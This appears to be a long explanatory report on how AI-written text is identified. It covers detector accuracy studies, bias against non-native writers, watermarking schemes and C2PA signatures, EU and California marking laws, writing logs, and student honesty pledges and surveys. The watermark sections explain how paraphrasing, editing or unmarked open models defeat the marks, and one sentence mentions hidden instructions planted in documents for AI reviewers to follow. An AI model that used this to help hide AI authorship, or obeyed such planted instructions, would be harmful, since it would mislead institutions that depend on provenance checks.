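### Tests in 2025 and 2026

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) independently tested AI-text detectors on 1,992 human passages, including news, novels, reviews and résumés, and on versions of them written by four language models. Pangram's AUROC was at least 0.998 for every genre and model, and it produced almost no false positives or false negatives on medium and long passages. Two other commercial detectors, Originality.ai and GPTZero, kept false positives at or below 1 percent on longer texts but performed poorly on very short ones, The Decoder reports. RoBERTa, a free detector trained on output from a much older model, did little better than guessing. It misclassified up to 78 percent of human text as AI-generated, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study (2025).

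Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first decide the highest false-positive rate it can tolerate. It can then adjust each detector's threshold to meet that cap and compare how much AI text each one still catches. Only Pangram met a cap of 0.5 percent without missing much more AI text.

In 2026, Epoch AI tested detectors on 495 human passages of about 500 words each. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI-written, while Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. No detector missed more than 2 of the 297 passages that chatbots wrote in response to plain requests. Detectors miss AI text more often when people disguise it with rewriting software or by having the model imitate a particular author.

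General-purpose models can now also detect AI-written text when asked who wrote it. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues compared several of these models with the detector Pangram 4.1 on 24 public datasets in *Frontier models need only one text* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram each caught 97 percent of fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Gemini flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but the result agrees with the independent tests.

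A detector can't catch 97 percent of AI texts with almost no false positives unless TV is at least about 0.97, so these results imply that human and AI writing still differ widely for ordinary chatbot prose of reasonable length. The pessimistic case that Sadasivan and colleagues described does not yet hold for such prose, but it may well apply to texts of a sentence or two, or to human writing that AI has only touched up.

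As a rule of thumb, a detector that makes no mistakes on n texts could still have a true error rate as high as 3/n. That limit is 0.6 percent for Epoch AI's 495 passages and 0.03 percent for the 9,687 texts that Desai and colleagues used.

The age of the test texts is a harder problem. Researchers mostly test detectors on human writing from before ChatGPT because they can't be sure that people wrote later texts unaided. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the published abstracts from 2013–2015, but 15 and 9 percent, respectively, of those from 2023–2025. Most of the increase could be real AI use, but some could be false alarms on current human writing. Nobody can separate the two without knowing how people wrote the abstracts.

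A detector's false-positive rate also depends on which results count as flagged. Pangram and GPTZero can label a text "Human", "Mixed" or "AI". In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's false-positive rate was about ten times higher when the researchers also counted "Mixed" labels and low-confidence results as flags. A school that treats any label other than "Human" as suspicious can't rely on a false-positive rate calculated for the "AI" label alone.

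### Human writing that AI has polished

Many rules allow writers to use AI for grammar and style but not for content. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tests whether detectors can tell these uses apart. The researchers took human reviews from 2017 or earlier and had language models produce versions with different amounts of AI help, for a total of 50,156 reviews. In one version, a model improved the grammar, flow and clarity of a human review under instructions not to change the content.

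Pangram and GPTZero did best of the five detectors tested. In the harder part of the test, which used newer models, they labelled 3.1 and 3.4 percent of the polished reviews "AI". The conference NeurIPS received more than 75,000 reviews in 2025. If every reviewer had polished their reviews this way, a 3 percent error rate would mean about 2,250 false accusations.

Pangram labelled 74.7 percent of the other polished reviews "Human", while GPTZero gave that label to 10.5 percent. An organiser who bans all AI help and acts on every "Mixed" or "AI" label would therefore miss about three-quarters of these reviews with Pangram and about a tenth with GPTZero. An organiser who allows polishing but acts on the same labels would wrongly accuse about a quarter of the reviewers with Pangram and about nine-tenths with GPTZero.

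Karr and colleagues had a model refine published abstracts, and detectors placed far more of the results on the "AI" side than in the study by Saha and colleagues. Pangram scored 64 to 80 percent of the refined abstracts above the halfway mark, and GPTZero 38 to 49 percent. The instructions probably explain much of the difference between the studies. Karr and colleagues asked the model to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which leaves room for rewriting, while Saha and colleagues told it to preserve the content and discarded reviews that had grown by more than a quarter. When Saha and colleagues loosened their instructions, models added new points to the reviews, and Pangram labelled more of them "AI". A writer who asks a chatbot to "improve this" may not know whether it will make light edits or more substantial changes.

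A newer approach is to ask separately who wrote the words and who had the ideas. Desai and colleagues tested this on a sample of 860 texts. When a person had supplied the ideas and AI the wording, six leading models wrongly credited the ideas to AI in 0.7 to 4.1 percent of cases, with Claude Fable 5.2 having the lowest rate. Polishing rules need this distinction, but most of these models still make mistakes about as often as the detectors that Saha and colleagues judged unfit to enforce such rules.

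### People writing in a second language

Much of the distrust of detectors goes back to a small experiment, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), which ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. Schnell reports that the detectors flagged an average of 61.3 percent of these essays but were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders. Of the 91 essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. If the detectors' mistakes had been unrelated, all seven would have flagged the same essay in about three cases at most, so a second or third detector would have protected these writers much less than it protected the owners of web pages.

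The likely cause was the essays' low perplexity, meaning that their wording was predictable. People with a smaller vocabulary choose more predictable words, and the essays that all seven detectors flagged were especially predictable. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the essays looked more human to the detectors, and the average flag rate fell to 11.6 percent.

Whether this still happens depends on the detector. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 free detectors on manuscripts by non-native academics, before and after a native speaker had edited them. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, false-positive rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The four detectors that used simple word-probability statistics flagged almost everything, while Binoculars, which compares probabilities from two language models, flagged almost nothing. Human editing cut the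 rate from 16.7 to 7.6 percent for one detector and raised it from 25.2 to 31.6 percent for another. These detectors evidently respond to style, but differ in which styles they flag.

Most of the reassuring figures on commercial detectors come from the companies that sell them. Pangram reports a false-positive rate of 0.032 percent on non-native English, compared with 0.01 percent in general, and says the difference is not significant. For its rival Turnitin, Pangram gives false-positive rates of 1.4 percent for non-native writers and 1.3 percent for native ones on texts of at least 300 words. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin itself found a significant gap only on shorter texts. The paper also describes anecdotal reports of detectors flagging autistic people's writing. Some outside evidence agrees with the vendors' figures. Schnell describes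 detectors built by researchers for essays in a graduate admissions test, and these were nearly perfect and showed no disadvantage for non-native writers. The 2023 rates are therefore a poor guide to the best current detectors, but a school that uses a free detector may still see similar rates.

### What a flag can support

Flags are good evidence about a group. A university could run all its essays through a detector with known error rates, estimate how many came from AI, and compare that with how many students declared using AI. This would give a second estimate of h, alongside an anonymous survey, without having to accuse anyone. The university would first have to decide how to count AI-polished essays, since they could easily make up most of the gap between the detector estimate and the declarations.

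A case against one student takes more steps. Schnell separates the finding that a text resembles AI writing from three further claims: that AI produced it, that this person used AI, and that doing so broke the rules. A detector provides evidence only about whether the text resembles AI writing and whether AI produced it. In the University of North Carolina case, even a correct flag would not have shown whether the lawyer or his volunteer helpers had used AI. A flag also conflicts with "I did not use AI" much more than with "I used AI to tidy my grammar". Passing a detector confirms neither statement, as the 400 undetected AI texts in the table's first column show.

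A student accused of using AI can't easily contest a detector's score, because the detector has no original to show. A plagiarism checker points to the source, so anyone can compare the two passages. General-purpose models do give reasons and quote the text, but their reasons can be bad. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy on AI-worded texts with human ideas fell from 80 to 35 percent when it argued from a date in a text that the text must be older than language models.

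A flag is still a sound reason to ask questions, especially where AI use is common and the detector rarely errs. Where fewer than half of flags are right, most of the students questioned will be innocent, so the teacher should begin without presuming guilt. Schnell suggests asking why the student chose an example, or how the argument would change under a new assumption. The answers provide evidence that further analysis of the essay could not. They are still imperfect, because an honest student can freeze, and one who used AI can study the essay beforehand.

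Garland, like Karr and colleagues, opposes punishing anyone on a detector score alone. A defender of detectors could reply that an error rate of one in several thousand is better than that of most evidence a misconduct panel hears, which is a serious argument when an essay is long and fully AI-written. But the rate is an average over mostly old texts by other people, and the panel doesn't know whether an accused student writes unusually like a chatbot or used AI only to polish. Drafts, notes and an interview can help settle that, and a finding against the student should rest on them.

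## Watermarks, signed file histories and writing records

A detector has to use the words alone to infer how a text was written. Finding out is easier if the AI company has put a pattern in the wording that it can recognise later, or if the writer has kept a record of the drafting. This kind of evidence has to be created while the work is still being made.

### The green-list watermark

An AI system watermarks a text by leaving a statistical pattern in its choice of words. One of the simplest methods comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before each new token, the program that runs the model does the following:

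1. It converts the previous token into a number with a fixed formula.
2. It feeds that number into a random number generator, which puts a share g of the vocabulary on a "green" list and the rest on a "red" list.
3. It adds a small bonus to the model's score for every green token.
4. It draws the next token using the adjusted scores.

The lists change at every step, so a word that is green after "the" may be red after "a", and readers notice nothing. Anyone who knows the formula and the generator can rebuild each list from the text itself, without the model, and count the green tokens. A person who wrote the text without knowing the lists would land on green about a share g of the time. The test measures how far the count exceeds that:

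z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

Here T is the number of tokens and G is the number of green ones. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. Suppose a text has 200 tokens and g is 0.25. Chance alone would make about 50 green, give or take 6.1. If 90 are green, z is 40 divided by 6.1, or about 6.5, and the probability of getting that many by chance is below one in a billion.

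Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z is above 4, which should happen to about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. This false-positive rate follows from the random lists, whereas the makers of ordinary detectors have to measure theirs on old human writing. It also shouldn't depend on style, because someone writing in a second language is no more likely than a native speaker to choose green words. But repetition can raise it. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a biography written by a person that repeats the name fifty times contains fifty green tokens from that pair alone, so a careful detector counts each repeated pair once.

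The bonus affects the choice of word only where several would fit. After "Barack", a model will almost always write "Obama", whatever colour that word is assigned, and in a line of computer code it may have no choice. In a test on news-style passages of 200 tokens, the detector caught 98.4 percent. Most of the misses were passages in which the model had few choices, typically because it was reciting memorised text.

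Watermarks in short texts are hard to detect for a different reason. The excess of green tokens grows in proportion to T, but chance fluctuations grow only with √T, so z is small when T is small. Editing also weakens the signal, and the share of positions affected is larger than the share of tokens changed. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a version in which each list depends on the previous h tokens, so a changed token spoils the test at its own position and at the next h positions. If someone changes a quarter of the tokens at random, the fraction of positions that keep their signal is only 0.75^(h + 1), which is 56 percent for h = 1 and 24 percent for h = 4. The table gives z for texts that were 45 percent green before editing, as in the example above.

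| Tokens | z, unedited | z, a quarter changed, h = 1 | z, a quarter changed, h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 6.5 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| 400 | 9.2 | 5.2 | 2.2 |

With a threshold of 4, the 50-token text escapes even unedited, and with h = 4 all the edited ones escape.

OpenAI's figures for its own watermark, textGrain, show the same weaknesses. Rijo (2026) reports them in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. At a target false-positive rate of 1 percent, the detector found the mark in about 80 percent of 200-token passages on psychology and 95 percent of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where a writer has less freedom in choosing words. Detection fell to 17 percent after a quarter of the words were changed.

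### SynthID-Text and where companies use it

The green-list bonus pushes a model towards words it would otherwise have chosen less often. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text can avoid this by changing only the source of the randomness. It draws several candidates for the next token from the model's ordinary probabilities and pairs them off in a tournament. A secret key and the few preceding tokens determine each candidate's score of 0 or 1, which looks random to anyone without the key. The higher score in each pair wins, a random draw settles ties, and the winners meet in further rounds with new scores until one token is left.

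In each round, an ordinary token scores 1 half the time. The winner of a match between two different candidates scores 1 three-quarters of the time, because it scores 0 only if both candidates do. A detector with the key recomputes the scores and checks whether their average is higher than in ordinary text. If only one next word is possible, every candidate is the same and the tournament adds no signal. Averaged over all possible keys, each candidate in a match is equally likely to win, so words appear as often as they would without the mark. Nature Asia reports that a test on about 20 million live Gemini responses suggested that this mode did not lower the quality of the text.

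In May 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) described its watermarking system for Gemini's text and warned that it "isn't a silver bullet". Anthropic now uses a version of it in Claude and marks text worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the mark to one region, according to its *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). By early December 2026, Anthropic listed 19 Claude models as marked, although its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that the mark may be unreliable on six older ones under some settings. OpenAI took a narrower approach in October. It is marking text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex by default only for eligible users in the EU, but customers who build on its models can turn the mark on anywhere. A ChatGPT essay may therefore carry a mark if the student is in Dublin, but probably not if the student is in Ohio.

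A watermark also misrepresents how much someone relied on AI. It attaches to words the model chose, so it tracks what Fang and colleagues call directness and misses the other three factors. If Claude corrects only the grammar of a student's essay, the changed words may be too few to register. But if Claude translates an essay the student wrote in Portuguese, it chooses every word, so the whole text carries the mark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) makes the same point about press releases that people draft and then ask Claude to clean up or translate. By contrast, a student who takes a whole argument from Claude and writes it up in their own words leaves no mark. Anthropic accepts that its watermark cannot separate "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this".

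### Who holds the key

Companies generally keep their detection keys to themselves. Anthropic's text detector is in private preview for eligible organisations, such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and educational institutions. Rijo reports that OpenAI considers applications from researchers and expert organisations case by case, and that it cites "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives" as its reason for keeping the tool off the public web.

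That caution is reasonable at a 1 percent false-positive rate. If 2 percent of submitted texts are watermarked and the detector catches 80 percent of those, only 62 percent of its flags will be correct. A stricter threshold would raise that share but miss more short watermarked texts.

Each key works only on one company's output, so a university would need access to every company's detector. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, suggests a central service that would pass a text to each participating company. Publishing the keys instead would let an accused student repeat the test, but would also make marks easier to forge. Puccetti warns that even if the keys are secret, someone can edit a marked text to say something offensive without removing the company's mark. This is possible because the mark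 is robust enough to survive honest editing.

A watermark gives a reader evidence that the writer doesn't control. The company's own statement that it marks its text is harder to check. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to check this claim for Claude using only prompts and responses. A published test that works on models the tester has watermarked found no watermark in ten set-ups on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked. Desyatirikov used an open model to show one way this can happen. If the watermarking program skips any context it has already seen in the prompt, the watermark stays active but the test examines only unmarked words.

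In a redesigned test, Fable's word choices did shift with the preceding digits, while two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet marked showed little shift. After Anthropic marked those two, one of them showed a shift of the same size. This is decent evidence of a watermark, but Desyatirikov called the planned test inconclusive because an open model with no watermark showed an equally large shift in a similar test, and because Fable had refused some prompts more than others. An organisation with access to the detector can check much more easily by generating text with Claude and submitting it, but everyone else mostly has to trust Anthropic.

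### Rewriting and unmarked models

Better design is unlikely to make text watermarks permanent. A *strong* watermark is one that nobody with limited computing power can erase without making the text significantly worse. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that strong watermarks are impossible under two main assumptions. The person trying to erase the watermark must be able to recognise a good answer and must have some way to produce others of similar quality.

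The argument assumes that people might write any of the good answers to a prompt, so a detector that rarely flags human writing must treat most of those answers as unmarked. It also assumes that someone can range widely enough over equally good answers. That person will then eventually reach an unmarked one. Both assumptions seem plausible for essays, and Zhang and colleagues expect them to become easier to satisfy as models improve. The argument might not apply to a prompt with only a few good answers, but such a prompt also leaves little room for a watermark.

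The theorem concerns people who try to erase a watermark. It doesn't apply to a student who pastes in a chatbot's answer, and Anthropic expects its watermark to survive light editing at least in part. But the people most determined to hide AI use are the most likely to evade a watermark, which limits how much it can raise p, their chance of exposure.

People who want to avoid a watermark may not need to erase it, because they can use a model without one. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters for anyone to download. The watermarks described above are added by the program that picks each token, and people who download the model run that program themselves, so they can leave the watermark out. In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and colleagues propose putting the mark in the parameters so that it comes with the download. That helps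 only if developers adopt it, and many open models without it are already available. A hidden-instruction mark, which someone plants in a document for an AI model to follow, doesn't need the developer's help, and a conference has used such marks on its reviewers.

### Signed file histories

Images, audio files and formatted documents can carry information alongside their content. The open standard C2PA (Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity) uses this to store a record of a file's history. The program that creates a file records what it did, such as generating an image with AI, and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the content. It then signs both with a private key, which a certificate links to a company. If another program that supports the standard edits the file, it can add a signed entry that refers back to the first. Anyone can check the signatures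 with the matching public keys, without asking the company for access. Chips can sign reports about the software they run in much the same way.

The signer is usually the maker of the software or the camera, so the record doesn't depend on the author's honesty. When Claude produces a picture, Anthropic's signed note records that Claude made or processed it, but doesn't identify the user. A valid signature shows that the note came from Anthropic's system and that the content still matches the fingerprint. If someone edits the picture in a program that doesn't support C2PA, the fingerprint no longer matches, so a reader can tell that something changed but not what.

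Cameras can sign their photographs too, so C2PA is one of the few methods that can support a claim that AI was *not* involved. The signature shows that a camera recorded the picture, but the photographer may have pointed the camera at an AI-generated image on a screen.

Converting a file, re-saving it or taking a screenshot can remove the signed record that names the tool and lists the edits. The picture looks the same, and nobody can tell from the file whether it ever had a record. OpenAI therefore adds a SynthID watermark to its images as well as C2PA metadata. Watermarks generally carry less context but are part of the picture itself, according to OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT Images*. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* describes a public tool that checks for both.

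C2PA helps less with text, because text pasted into a web form cannot carry metadata. A student can copy an essay out of a signed document and submit it without the signature. Puccetti recommends combining signed metadata with watermarks, but adds that someone can still remove the metadata and then alter the watermarked words.

### The laws on marking

The law now partly determines how many AI texts carry a mark. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect it as artificial. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026, according to a timeline from Switas. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible". That qualification matters for text, because none of the five types of method that Puccetti compared met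 all the requirements alone. The Act also exempts AI that assists with standard editing, but Puccetti notes that it doesn't define assistance. This leaves companies with the same problem as a student who wonders whether a grammar tool counts as "use".

On 10 June 2026, the European Commission published the final version of a code of practice that fills in some of the detail (Jones Day, *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can rely on its measures to show that they comply with Article 50, while other companies have to prove that their own methods are adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the Commission.

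Organisations that publish AI output have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. They need not disclose the text if a person reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*, a law firm's commentary, adds that the review must be genuine and documented. A publisher can thus avoid disclosure by claiming human review. The documentation may show that an editor opened and approved the article, but not how carefully the editor read it.

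California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, the same week as the EU rules, after legislators postponed it from January. It requires companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, and to offer a free detection tool. It doesn't cover text. From January 2027, the amended law also forbids large online platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data that follows widely used standards, where technically feasible. This addresses one of the most common ways files lose their history, but people can still take screenshots, which don't preserve the data.

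### When a check finds no mark

A mark can show that AI was involved, but a missing mark can't rule it out. Let s be the share of AI texts in which a check finds a mark, and f the false-positive rate. As with a detector's flag, finding a mark multiplies the odds that a text came from AI by s/f. Finding none multiplies them by (1 − s)/(1 − f), or about 1 − s when f is small.

Suppose half of all AI texts come from marked models and a detector catches 80 percent of those. The check then flags 40 percent of AI texts (s), and suppose it wrongly flags 1 percent of human texts (f). If a text had a 30 percent chance of coming from AI before the check, finding a mark raises that to 94 percent, while finding none lowers it only to 21 percent. Even if every company marked its text and s rose to 80 percent, the chance would still be about 8 percent after a check that found no mark.

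These figures overstate how well watermarks can test a signed denial. Someone who plans to lie about using AI can choose an unmarked model or rewrite the answer, so s is lower among liars than among AI users in general. A reader would also have to check for the mark of every company whose model the writer might have used. A mark can therefore expose a false "no", but finding no mark is only weak evidence that a "no" is true, which is the problem of completeness again.

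### Writing records and human-authorship marks

A writer who used no AI needs evidence of their own work. Google Docs keeps a dated history of changes. Grammarly's Authorship tool also records which passages the writer typed, which they pasted in and which they generated with AI. A 600-word block that appears in one second is strong evidence against a claim to have typed every word, though the writer may have pasted it from their own notes.

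As with emails, a history on a company's server is stronger evidence than a recording on the writer's own laptop. But even a perfect log shows only what happened in one document. Retyping a 2,000-word chatbot essay at 40 words a minute takes 50 minutes, and the log would record every keystroke as human. Real drafting usually involves more pauses, deletions and rearranging, so an attentive reader might notice the difference, but a patient cheat can imitate those too. Keeping a log makes lying slower, which probably deters some people, but readers still have to trust the writer's claim that the words were their own.

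A log also gives honest students some of the proof that unravelling depends on, though students who write by hand, or who object to software that records every keystroke, would still lack that proof. Puccetti expects schools to increasingly use self-contained AI systems whose logs tutors can read. Those logs would reliably show what a student asked the school's system, but not whether the student also used a chatbot on their phone.

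"Human authored" marks rely almost entirely on the writer's word. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, has offered one since January 2025. The author declares that a person wrote the book, apart from minor uses of AI such as checking spelling and grammar, and the Guild lists the book in a public database. The Guild calls this certification, but no outsider inspects the work, so a reader who looks up the book can confirm that the author made the declaration but not that it is true.

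An author caught in a false declaration could lose the mark and much of their reputation, so the scheme raises F, the penalty for lying, but does little to raise p, the chance of being caught. The Guild could raise p by asking a random sample of authors for their drafts and writing histories, though an author who had retyped a chatbot's text could supply those too.

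## Student honesty pledges and AI declarations

Many universities take a student's word about AI use, much as the Authors Guild takes an author's. Students submit a signed statement with the essay, and usually nobody asks for the drafts. Because p, the chance of exposure, is low, the statement's reliability depends heavily on m, the student's discomfort at lying. Psychologists have tried for years to raise m with signatures and promises, but their most famous result turned out to be based partly on fabricated data.

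### Signing at the top of the form

*Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) claimed that people are more honest if they sign a form before filling it in rather than afterwards. In the first of two laboratory experiments, 101 students solved puzzles, reported their own scores on a mock tax form and were paid according to those scores. Some signed a declaration at the top that the form was "correct and complete", some signed it at the bottom, and some saw no declaration. Reported scores were much lower, by about one standard deviation, among those who signed at the top than among those who signed at the bottom.

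The paper also described a field experiment with 13,488 car insurance customers, who had a reason to understate how far they drove. Those who signed at the top reported about 10 percent more miles. Governments began to redesign forms based on the finding.

All five researchers behind the original 2012 study later joined a team that tested again whether signing an honesty pledge at the top of a form, rather than the bottom, reduces dishonesty. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six experiments with 5,794 people, none of which showed an effect. One repeated the first 2012 experiment with 1,235 people, enough to detect an effect a tenth as large as the original, and found a difference of 0.04 standard deviations. Among those who signed at the bottom, 56 percent still overstated their scores.

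Kristal and colleagues also noticed that the two groups of drivers had differed before anyone signed. One group's odometers averaged 75,035 miles and the other's 59,693, a gap that random assignment of so many customers would almost never produce. In August 2021, the blog Data Colada published evidence that somebody had fabricated the mileage data. The distances driven were spread almost evenly between 0 and 50,000 miles and then stopped abruptly, whereas real distances cluster around a typical value. The journal retracted the paper on 13 September 2021, according to Many Co-Authors (2023), a website where researchers account for the data in their joint papers. In 2023, Data Colada reported signs of tampering in the first laboratory experiment too.

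These replications compare signing at the top of a form with signing at the bottom, so they don't show that signing is useless. Kristal and colleagues say they have too little evidence to judge whether signing is better than not signing, although two of the experiments found no difference between signing at the bottom and not signing. This last comparison is more relevant to universities, because students have normally finished the essay when they sign an AI declaration.

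### Promising before the work

There is better evidence for promises made in advance. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, tested 21 honesty oaths that 44 researchers had proposed and selected. In the study, 21,506 people in Britain and the United States played an online game in which they could earn more money by evading tax. Some took one of the oaths first, and others took none.

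Zickfeld and colleagues found that ten of the 21 oaths significantly raised tax compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. The other eleven had no significant effect, although specialists had thought them worth testing. According to Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior*, how and when people took the oath mattered as well as its wording. Neither experts nor laypeople could predict which oaths would work best, so a university that drafts its own pledge has little idea whether it will work well.

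The experiment tested promises without punishment, so it comes close to isolating an oath's effect on m. Suppose the most effective oath worked as well for AI declarations, raising h, the share of AI users who admit it, from 25 to 33.5 percent. If 80 percent of students had used AI, the share of denials that are false would fall from 75 to 73 percent. Even that estimate may be optimistic, because the players took their oath shortly before a brief game, whereas a student who signs a pledge at enrolment may not write the essay until months later.

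### Honour codes

Under the traditional honour codes at some American colleges, students pledge not to cheat, often sit exams without an invigilator, and may have to report classmates who cheat and help judge their cases. In *Academic Dishonesty* (1993), Donald McCabe and Linda Treviño surveyed more than 6,000 students at 31 American colleges and found less self-reported cheating at those with codes. Students' own cheating was more strongly related to how much they thought their classmates cheated than to whether their college had a code.

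Colleges with long-standing codes tend to be small, residential and selective, and each of these traits could reduce cheating without a code. A code may also attract applicants who like the idea of one. Codes usually come with harsh penalties and classmates who may report an offence, so they can raise F and p as well as m. The pledge is the easiest part for a large university to copy, but copying it alone leaves out the penalties and the reporting by classmates.

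Self-reports add another problem, because a code might make students less willing to *admit* cheating. Suppose 40 percent of students have cheated at each of two colleges, only one of which has a code. If three-quarters of the cheaters admit it in a survey at the college without a code, but only half do at the college with one, the survey will show cheating rates of 30 and 20 percent. The code will appear to have cut cheating by a third when it has only made students more secretive. McCabe and Treviño's results may still reflect a real effect, but a survey that asks students directly can't distinguish less cheating from less willingness to admit it.

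### What students do with the AI box

AI declarations differ in what they commit a student to. The University of Birmingham's *Acknowledging and Citing the Use of Generative AI by Students* offers this sentence, adapted from University College London: "No content generated by AI tools has been presented as my own work." A student who asked a chatbot to plan the essay and find the sources could truthfully sign that, provided they acknowledged or rewrote whatever it produced. The University of Cambridge's *Template declaration of the use of generative artificial intelligence* quotes the university's rule that unacknowledged AI content in assessed work is misconduct unless the assignment says otherwise.

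The best-known study of whether students comply is by Chahna Gonsalves at King's Business School in London, which had added a compulsory AI declaration to its coursework coversheet. Her main figure is 74 percent, but accounts differ on what it measures. *Disclosure or Disarray?*, a magazine article by Kohli that quotes Gonsalves at length, describes it as the share of AI users who did not declare their use. *Why students don’t disclose AI usage (and how faculty can address it)*, a blog post from Trinka, which sells software for recording how students write, says that up to 74 percent of students left the declaration blank while filling in the rest of the form.

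If 74 percent of AI users stayed silent, h, the share of users who declared their use, was 26 percent. If 74 percent of all students left the box blank, h could be almost any value, because some of them had nothing to declare. Either way, many students skipped the question, which takes less nerve than lying, and the school evidently accepted their coursework anyway. Trinka lists the four reasons Gonsalves identified: fear of academic consequences, unclear guidelines, inconsistent enforcement and the influence of other students.

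Universities can deal with blank declaration forms by following up with students. *AI Use in Assessment in Management Courses* (Hoang, Schulte and Horozoglu, 2025) reports that staff on two management courses at the London School of Economics ran two rounds of surveys in 2023/24 so that every student would make a declaration. A case study in the University of Cape Town's *Demonstrating responsible AI use* reports that every student on one course completed the form and only a handful seemed dishonest. But the convenor could spot only the declarations that looked wrong, so a convincing lie would have counted as honest.

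Students can reasonably fear the consequences of declaring AI use even where the rules permit it. Times Higher Education's *Academics ‘marking students down’ when they suspect AI use* describes research by Jiahui Luo and Phillip Dawson in which some lecturers thought that unaided work deserved a higher grade than AI-assisted work of equal quality. The lecturers changed their minds when somebody pointed out that the guidelines allowed declared use, but a student can't know whether anyone will remind the marker.

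*Trained to stop learning* (2026), a study by the British higher education publisher Wonkhe, combines focus groups with a survey of 1,055 students at 52 institutions. One languages student avoided AI partly because declaring it might affect their mark. A business student had one tutor who encouraged using AI as a guide and another who forbade it, and then had to sign a statement that no AI was involved. If a form offers only that statement, a student who followed the first tutor's advice has to make a false declaration.

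Wonkhe concludes that declarations penalise honest students and catch none of the heavy users. The interviews give some support to the first claim. The second is a reasonable guess, but the study did not compare declarations with how students had used AI, and the report describes heavy users only as "presumably" the least likely to declare honestly. In Kohli's article, Jeannie Marie Paterson of the University of Melbourne argues more modestly that a declaration should not be the sole basis for a penalty, because students who hide their AI use would then do better than those who admit it.

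### Asking without making anyone confess

To estimate what share of denials are false, a university also needs u, the share of students who used AI, and surveys give very different figures for it. The Star's *AI use by undergraduate students is nearly universal, survey suggests* (2026) reports a British survey in which nearly all undergraduates said they used generative AI to help with assessed work. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) covers more than 6,000 students at seven British universities, 32 percent of whom said they did not use it for their studies at all. If h is 26 percent and a blank counts as a "no", about 61 percent of denials are false when u is 68 percent, and about 93 percent are false when u is 95 percent.

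Some of the disagreement may come from students not answering entirely truthfully. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, asked 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers'. The two answers differed by 30 percentage points. KQED points out that students could be underreporting their own use, overestimating their peers' use, or both.

A *list experiment* avoids having to guess about other people. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, ran one at a Vietnamese university in May 2023:

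1. They gave 457 students four harmless statements, such as "You intend to attend summer courses this summer", and asked only *how many* they agreed with. The average was 1.821.
2. They gave another 467 students the same four statements plus one about having cheated with ChatGPT. The average was 2.058.
3. They had assigned students to the groups at random, so the harmless statements should add about 1.821 to both averages. The remaining 0.237 is the share who had cheated, or 23.7 percent.

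A list experiment asks students how many statements on a list are true of them, so a student who answers "3" does not reveal which three. When the researchers asked the first group directly, only 9.6 percent said they had cheated. Students were quite open about their intentions, perhaps because an intention feels less incriminating than a past offence. When asked directly, 22.5 percent said they intended to cheat with ChatGPT, and a list experiment gave almost the same figure.

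Newton (2025), in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, repeated the exercise with British undergraduates in August 2024. When asked directly, 8.9 percent admitted cheating with AI in the past year, but the list experiment gave an estimate of 21.9 percent. In both countries, only about 40 percent of the estimated cheats admitted it, even in an anonymous survey. Presumably fewer would admit it on a signed form that goes to the person marking their work. Students who used AI within the rules have less to hide, so their h should be higher.

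These estimates are rough. Newton's list figure has a standard error of 6.5 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 35 percent, and at 9 percent hardly anyone would have been hiding anything. Nguyen and Goto's gap is about as uncertain, although two separate studies with nearly the same result are more convincing than either alone.

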